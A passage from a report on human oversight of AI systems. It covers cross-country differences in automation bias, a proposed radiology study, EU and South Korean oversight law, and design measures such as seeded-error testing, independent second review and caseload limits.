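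The same example shows how sampling can exaggerate a national gap. If 60% of the people in country A's online survey panel had degrees, measured trust there would be 59%, and the gap would grow from 14 points to 20. However, poor online sampling is unlikely to explain all the differences between countries. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analysed telephone interviews from 2019 and 2020 with 32,330 adults in 20 economies. The share who thought AI was good for society still ranged from 43% to 85% across those economies.

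Even so, the economy where people lived explained only 5% to 7% of the variation in their opinions, because people in the same place disagreed so much. A difference between national averages is therefore a poor guide to any one person. Suppose trust follows a bell curve with the same spread in two countries, and the averages are 0.3 standard deviations apart. If we pick one person at random from each country, the chance that the person from the more trusting country has the higher score is

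Φ(0.3 / √2) ≈ 58%

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. Someone who always bet on nationality would be wrong about 42% of the time.

| Gap between averages, in standard deviations | Chance that the person from the more trusting country scores higher |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 1.4 | 84% |

The difference in the last row is about as large as the largest national differences in pilots' attitudes to automation. Even with a difference that large, a guess based on nationality would be wrong about one time in six.

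Small gaps can still matter for a whole workforce, particularly if a few extremely trusting people miss most of the errors. If average trust differs by 0.3 standard deviations, about 2.3% of people in the less trusting country would be more than two standard deviations above its average, compared with about 4.5% of people in the more trusting country. A regulator might want to know that such people are about twice as common in one country as in the other.

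### A study that could isolate culture

Researchers can't assign people to cultures at random, but they could rule out most non-cultural explanations for differences between countries. To test whether deference to authority makes radiologists miss more of an AI's errors, for example, they could start by choosing a set of countries in which wealth and Hofstede's power distance scores are uncorrelated.

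| | Lower power distance | Higher power distance |
|---|---|---|
| Richer | Denmark (18) | Singapore (74) |
| Poorer | Costa Rica (35) | Philippines (94) |

Radiologists in Singapore should perform more like those in the Philippines if power distance matters most, and more like those in Denmark if wealth matters most.

The radiologists would need similar training, years of practice and experience with AI. They would all read the same 200 scans with the same AI software and time limit, and the researchers would insert wrong AI outputs in 20 of the scans. The researchers would then measure how often each radiologist caught the wrong outputs and how often they overrode correct ones in the other 180 scans. Each radiologist would also read a separate set of scans without AI, to measure their skill. Images need less translation than written cases, which makes it easier to keep the task equally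 hard in every country.

The researchers would need to sample many hospitals in each country, because practices vary between hospitals. Suppose catch rates at hospitals in the same country have a standard deviation of eight percentage points. If the researchers compared one hospital from each of two countries, the standard error of the difference between the countries would be at least 11 points, however many radiologists took part. With 20 hospitals per country, it could fall to about 2.5 points. The researchers would then have nearly a 90% chance of detecting an eight-point gap, which is about the size of the gap between the American and Turkish students' catch rates in the drone experiment.

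The researchers would also have to measure culture in the radiologists themselves, with questions that pass tests of measurement equivalence. They should ask both how the radiologists feel about authority and what they think their colleagues expect, since people may defer because of local norms they don't share. If deference is the cause, the more deferential radiologists in each country should catch fewer errors, and accounting for deference should shrink the gap between countries.

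A more deferential radiologist might also be less experienced or work in a stricter hospital, so researchers should randomly vary the pressure to defer. They could tell half the radiologists that the head of their department recommends the software, and let half of each group overrule it anonymously.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The gap disappears when radiologists have the same time, cases and software | Working conditions |
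| The gap disappears among radiologists with equal skill and experience with AI | Training or experience |
| Anonymity raises catch rates most in Singapore and the Philippines | Deference to authority |
| The gap remains, but deference doesn't predict catch rates within any country | Something national that the study did not measure |

Four country averages would still be too few to settle the question. Comparing radiologists within each country would give stronger evidence, because the researchers could recruit hundreds of people and assign the conditions at random.

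## How should oversight be designed when overseers differ?

Governments and employers can't wait for a study that isolates the effect of culture, because people already oversee AI in hospitals, banks and public offices. The European Union and South Korea have passed laws that require human oversight. But neither law clearly requires evidence that overseers catch errors, or that a safeguard tested in one country works in another.

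### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers. Its main rule on oversight, *Article 14*, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when something goes wrong, interpret its output correctly, overrule it in any situation and stop it safely.

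Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This requirement is a weak safeguard, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions did not prevent the bias.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The same software might therefore need two reviewers in one member state and only one in another.

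*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) cites research by Fussey and Murray on British police, who believed that a facial recognition system identified suspects correctly three times as often as it did. A second officer would help only if they didn't share that belief.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use a high-risk system, which the Act calls deployers, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the logs record what overseers did, they could show how often overseers accept the system's outputs. Calculating a catch rate would also require knowing which outputs were wrong.

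These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For aircraft, regulators only have to take the Act's requirements into account when they write aviation rules.

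The same regulation weakened organisations' general duty to teach staff about AI. They previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough, but now they must only take measures to support learning, without guaranteeing any individual's level of knowledge. Under Article 26, overseers of high-risk systems must still have the necessary training.

### What South Korea requires

South Korea's AI law and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists health care, hiring, lending, transport and student assessment among the fields in which AI can count as "high-impact".

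In South Korea, companies that offer high-impact AI must arrange for people to supervise it. According to *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, they must define when and how people can intervene, provide a way to interrupt the system, schedule inspections and train staff. They must also name a responsible manager and give that person's contact details.

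The Ministry of Science and ICT's *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, a non-binding guideline on the duties of high-impact AI operators, includes a checklist for companies. Its items on supervision cover alarms, manual controls, inspections and training, but include no test of whether supervisors catch errors. In one of the guideline's examples, a person steps in because the AI's confidence in its answer is 85%, below the company's threshold of 95%. Such a threshold helps catch errors in low-confidence answers, but a wrong answer given with 99% confidence would raise no alarm, so a person would have to notice it unprompted.

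ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), a report from an American think tank, argues that the law's duties for high-impact AI focus too much on process. It recommends that each ministry set measurable outcomes for AI systems in its field. The recommendation concerns the AI's performance, but a ministry could similarly set a target for the share of AI errors that overseers catch.

### Should tests of oversight be mandatory?

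The word "effectively" in Article 14 of the EU AI Act could support requiring evidence that oversight works, and the European Data Protection Supervisor already judges oversight by its effect on outcomes. But the Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Providers must test their systems and document which oversight measures are needed, which does not show that people find the errors once those measures are in place.

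The Act requires providers to consider where a system will be used when they choose data to train and test it. No similar rule covers the overseers. A company might therefore have to consider whether its data suit Greek job applicants, but not whether Greek recruiters notice the software's mistakes.

More detailed rules are being developed. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on human oversight, was open for public comment until 7 October. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leave advice on meeting the high-risk requirements to later guidelines. The final standard or those guidelines could still call for tests of overseers.

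Walter proposed such tests before lawmakers had agreed on the final Act. Every high-risk application would have to undergo them as part of the conformity assessment, the check a system must pass before it goes on sale. In the simplest version, researchers would compare outcomes with and without human oversight. If oversight failed to prevent harm or made it worse, nobody should rely on it.

An article in The Parliament Magazine calls for randomised trials and argues that a system shouldn't go into use in its current form if overseers can't prevent its biases from doing harm. This stricter rule seems safer than removing an ineffective overseer, which saves money but leaves the faulty system running.

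The result of Walter's simplest test can depend on how the testers weigh different mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, site A fails if all mistakes count equally, but passes if a missed error is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a wrong override. A regulator would have to set this weight before the test, or companies could choose one that let them pass.

Oversight may also serve to hold people accountable, which the test doesn't measure. *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) examines the claim that oversight makes AI fairer through accountability as well as by reducing bias and error. An applicant who loses a job because of software may want a person to answer for the decision, even if that person rarely catches mistakes. But it would be unfair to blame that person for every mistake if they had no realistic chance of catching them.

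Neither proposal calls for tests in more than one country. A provider normally goes through the conformity assessment once and can then sell throughout the EU, so a trial with Danish radiologists could be the only evidence behind a system used in Greece.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If a reviewer records their own answer before seeing the AI's, the AI can't influence it, and any disagreement is obvious. The record also shows when someone switches from a right answer to a wrong one. Raees and Papangelis list designs that improved reliance, including ones that make people think before accepting an answer.

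The main drawback of having reviewers decide alone before they see the AI's answer is the extra time. Suppose a case takes five minutes without AI and two minutes with it. Doing both would take seven minutes, longer than working without AI. Requiring this for a random tenth of cases would raise the average only from two minutes to two and a half. It would also give reviewers some practice at working unaided, but it would directly protect only the selected cases.

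Deciding first may also make people too attached to their answer. The health workers in Kano, who wrote a care plan first, rejected most of the model's helpful comments, and clinicians at Penda Health disliked taking back a plan they had already explained. Reviewers should therefore keep their first answer private until they have seen the AI's, especially where changing one's mind in public means losing face.

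No study seems to have tested whether this measure works equally well in different countries. Schultze and Chen had German and Chinese students estimate rainfall before seeing any advice, but a fair test would also need students in each country who saw the advice first.

### Explanations and confidence displays

An explanation can help a reviewer find the flaw in an answer, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Walter describes an experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which some participants received a simple explanation of a biased algorithm. These participants were more likely to recognise the bias, but their decisions were no better on average. Walter concludes that recognising bad advice and correcting it are separate skills.

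The best cross-country evidence comes from the drone experiment, in which American and Turkish students accepted far more routes once a display showed them the danger. The routes were always safe, so the display reduced under-reliance on good advice but might not have helped students reject bad advice.

Physicians were far less likely to resist a language model's wrong answers when those answers came with a citation. An explanation is probably safer if it points to evidence the reviewer can check quickly, such as the suspect area of a scan, than if it only gives reasons to accept the AI's answer. But checking takes time, and a busy reviewer may agree simply because an explanation is there.

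Confidence displays are useful only if the numbers are accurate for the kind of case and the language being reviewed. A threshold set for English let through many more errors in Tamil, so a company that sells the same system in both languages would need to set a separate threshold for each, using test cases with known answers in that language.

### Wording tested in each language

In one experiment, Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. A translated warning may therefore be weaker than the original, and back-translation would not reveal this.

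Designers could test each hedging phrase on readers of each language by showing them right and wrong answers with the phrase attached and measuring how often they accept each kind. If a hedge hardly changed how often readers of Japanese accepted answers, the designers might replace it with a number, a coloured label or an instruction to check a particular fact. These replacements would need the same test, since readers of different languages may not treat "70% certain" alike.

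The amount of testing grows with the number of languages. The EU published its 2026 amendments in 24 languages, and a provider that wanted to test 170 wrong answers in each would need more than 4,000 in total. It would also have to repeat some of the tests when a new model hedged at a different rate or its confident answers had a different error rate. A provider could reasonably begin with the warnings that matter most.

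### Training and feedback

General courses on AI may not be enough. The Pakistani physicians had learned how to evaluate a language model's output, but they still did much worse when its advice contained errors. Training on a system's known failures should do more to help reviewers catch those failures, because they learn what to look for. For example, they could practise on scans in which the software had mistaken an old scar for a tumour.

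The evidence is stronger for feedback on past decisions than for explanations. In the experiment by Biermann and colleagues, feedback improved participants' performance and their ability to identify bias. Walter cautions that feedback is most promising when the algorithm, task, data and person stay the same. Many AI providers update their models every few months, so reviewers may look for faults that no longer exist and overlook new ones.

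Feedback is also hard to provide if nobody learns the right answer, such as whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. Seeded errors avoid this problem because the organisation already knows the output is wrong and can tell the reviewer soon afterwards.

It is unclear whether the same course works equally well in different countries. Crew resource management training lost some of its effect when airlines exported it from the United States with few changes, and a course on AI could have the same problem. Training could also just make people more willing to object, whether or not the AI is wrong. An employer should therefore check that the catch rate rises without a large increase in false overrides.

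### A protected right to overrule

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to overrule a system, and Article 26 requires that they have the authority to do so. Neither rule protects them from a manager who complains about every override. If staff have to justify only their disagreements with the AI, as they apparently did at one German bank, an employer could also require a short reason for agreeing, or stop requiring reasons altogether.

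Small obstacles seem to discourage overseers from reporting or correcting errors, since extra effort reduced corrections in the annotation experiment and probably error reports in Kano. Overriding should therefore take no more clicks than accepting. Employers could also promise not to punish honest overrides that turn out to be wrong and let people raise concerns anonymously.

This measure makes overseers more willing to override the system but no better at telling when it is wrong, so false overrides would rise along with the catch rate. The extra false overrides would be worth accepting to catch haemorrhages, but not to catch minor billing mistakes.

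The theory of face cultures predicts that protecting overseers would help most where contradicting a manager's choice is embarrassing. Nobody appears to have tested this by randomly protecting some overseers in several countries. South Korea's rule on naming a responsible manager may lead that manager to check the system more carefully, or to pressure staff to avoid any override that could attract a complaint.

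### An independent second review

A second reviewer catches some of the errors the first misses, but how many depends on whether the two work independently. Suppose each reviewer alone would catch 60% of errors and wrongly reject 4% of correct outputs, and one objection is enough to stop an output.

| | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 4% |
| Two who judge independently | 84% | 8% |
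| Two who tend to make the same mistakes (correlation 0.5) | 72% | 6% |
| The second sees the first's approval and voices only a quarter of their own objections | 66% | 5% |

Two reviewers with the same training and the same software may find the same wrong outputs convincing, as in the third row. A junior reviewer who knows that a senior colleague has already approved an output may defer to that colleague, which could remove most of the benefit of a second review, as in the last row. The EU's rule for biometric identification requires two people to verify a match separately, and an employer can make independent judgments more likely by hiding each reviewer's answer from the other.

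Hiding the answers takes little effort and should be useful in any country, though presumably most where junior staff are reluctant to contradict seniors. No cross-country experiment seems to have tested it with AI.

Having a second reviewer check every output doubles the work and nearly doubles the wrong overrides. In the example of 1,000 cases with 50 errors, one reviewer would miss 20 errors and reject 38 correct outputs, while two independent reviewers would miss eight and reject 74. Organisations might therefore reserve a second review for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as an arrest.

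### Limits on caseload

More time per case lets a reviewer look at the evidence instead of just the AI's answer. The pathology experts relied on the AI somewhat more when they had only 10 seconds per image, but in the drone experiment a heavier workload had no significant overall effect on checking. Limiting caseloads is sensible when reviewers clearly lack time, but the evidence doesn't support the same limit for every task.

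Any limit should also account for how many cases the system sends to people. In the earlier example with a stricter threshold for Tamil, a team with seven and a half hours of reviewing time would have three minutes for each English case but only 68 seconds for each Tamil case.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a maximum caseload, though the "necessary support" in Article 26 could be read to include enough time. Cross-country evidence is limited. In the fast drone session, accuracy rose in Taiwan and Turkey but fell in the United States, so an employer can't assume the same limit would have the same effect everywhere. Employers would do better to raise the caseload gradually and watch for when the catch rate starts to fall.

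### How many seeded errors does a local test need?

To find out whether these measures work at a particular site, an organisation can place known wrong outputs among ordinary cases and count how many the reviewers correct. Suppose a hospital group suspects that reviewers catch 60% of errors at one site and 45% at another. The number of seeded errors it needs at each site is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

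The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if the sites don't differ. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a gap this large four times out of five. Detecting smaller gaps requires many more errors. To distinguish 70% from 62%, roughly the American and Turkish catch rates in the drone experiment, each site would need about 550 errors.

The figure of 170 assumes that the results are independent, as they would be if each error went to a different reviewer. If a few people supply all the results, one careless person can make the whole site look bad. The total then becomes

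170 × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of errors each reviewer sees and ρ measures how similar one reviewer's results are to each other. The table uses a ρ of 0.1.

| Reviewers at each site | Seeded errors per reviewer | Total per site |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 1 | 170 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 |
| 30 | 12 | 360 |
| 20 | 51 | 1,020 |
| 17 or fewer | No number is enough | – |

This correction applies if the hospital wants to learn about the site in general, including future hires. If it only wants to compare current staff, 170 errors is still about right, even with a small team.

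Seeded errors should also be rare, or reviewers will become more suspicious than usual. At one seeded error per 100 cases, the site with 50 reviewers would need 25,000 cases to include its 250 errors. If each reviewer handled 20 cases a day, the test would take 25 working days. A site that handled only 50 cases a day in total would need 500 working days, or about two years.

The group would also have to measure false overrides. Telling a 4% rate from a 2% rate would require about 1,140 outputs per site that experts had confirmed as correct, again assuming the results were independent.

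The sites should receive the same seeded errors, which should resemble the system's real mistakes. Staff should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. Most importantly, if a reviewer misses a seeded error, the software must stop it before it can affect a patient or applicant.

### One standard for everyone

The best argument for a uniform standard is equal protection. A patient has the same interest in a correct diagnosis in Athens as in Copenhagen, and shouldn't receive a weaker safeguard because local reviewers find it harder to object. Uniform rules are also easier to enforce. They don't depend on uncertain theories about culture. In most of the experiments, nationality explains only a small part of the differences between people.

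The argument for a common standard is much stronger when the standard specifies results rather than design. Suppose a regulator requires every hospital to have one reviewer and the same warning screen. If one hospital then catches 60% of errors and another catches 45%, their patients are unequally protected even though both hospitals followed the rule. A rule that every hospital must catch at least 60% of errors, with a limit on false overrides, would let the weaker hospital decide how to improve.

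A poor clinic might fail a strict minimum standard and lose a useful system. Its patients could then be worse off than with imperfect oversight, especially if they have no specialist to turn to. A regulator would have to compare the care the clinic provides with the system to the care it could realistically provide without AI.

### Adapting to national culture

Those who favour adapting oversight to national culture can argue that designers need a starting point, because no site has performance data before a system goes into use. If research suggests that people in a country rarely contradict their seniors, anonymous overrides are a reasonable first choice. Some adaptation is also necessary, since Greek reviewers need warnings in Greek. In the robot experiment by Wang and colleagues, participants were more likely to follow a robot whose style suited their culture.

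Critics say that tailoring oversight to culture is stereotyping. They have a strong case, because many predictions based on culture have failed. Chien and colleagues expected Turkish students to check the software more than Americans did, but the Turkish students checked it less. A designer who had trusted the prediction might not have reminded them to check, even though they needed reminders most. An employer who supervised people more closely because of their nationality would also treat many of them unfairly, and might break discrimination law.

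Defenders reply that uniform designs are already adapted to particular cultures. A design that requires reviewers to object openly, under their own names, suits people who are used to disagreeing with a manager. A warning written in English and then translated relies on English readers' habits. Psychologists also mostly study people in WEIRD societies, so designs based on their research may suit those people best.

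The reply is a persuasive criticism of untested standard designs, but it doesn't follow that nationality should decide which design a person gets. A company could instead let all reviewers override the system anonymously. This would help reviewers who fear embarrassment, wherever they live, and confident reviewers could still object openly. Cultural research would help the company think of such features and choose where to test them.

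### Adapting to measured performance

Measuring how overseers at each site respond to automation avoids guessing from their nationality. It also suits workplaces with staff from many countries, such as the airline with around 50 nationalities in its cockpits, and it can detect changes. The radiologists who rejected far fewer of the clots flagged by the software in its second year of use would have needed a new assessment, whatever their culture.

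Measuring individuals is less reliable. A reviewer who truly catches 60% of errors could easily score from about 40% to 80% on 20 seeded errors. If managers gave extra training to everyone below 50%, they would often choose people who had been unlucky. The measurements could also become a form of surveillance, and reviewers who feared punishment might reject more outputs to protect their scores. The observers who studied airline crews in the 1990s promised confidentiality, and a hospital could do the same by showing each reviewer's results only to that reviewer.

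Small clinics have the greatest difficulty because they may never collect enough seeded errors, but they could combine their results with those of similar clinics. Suppose catch rates average 60% across a group, with a standard deviation of eight points between clinics, and one clinic catches 18 of 40 seeded errors, or 45%. The best estimate of that clinic's true catch rate is about 52%, which gives roughly equal weight to its own result and the group average.

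Clinics should be treated as similar if they share the same software, language, caseload and type of staff, all of which they can record. Nationality could be added if it improved the estimates. A clinic's own results should count for more as they accumulate.
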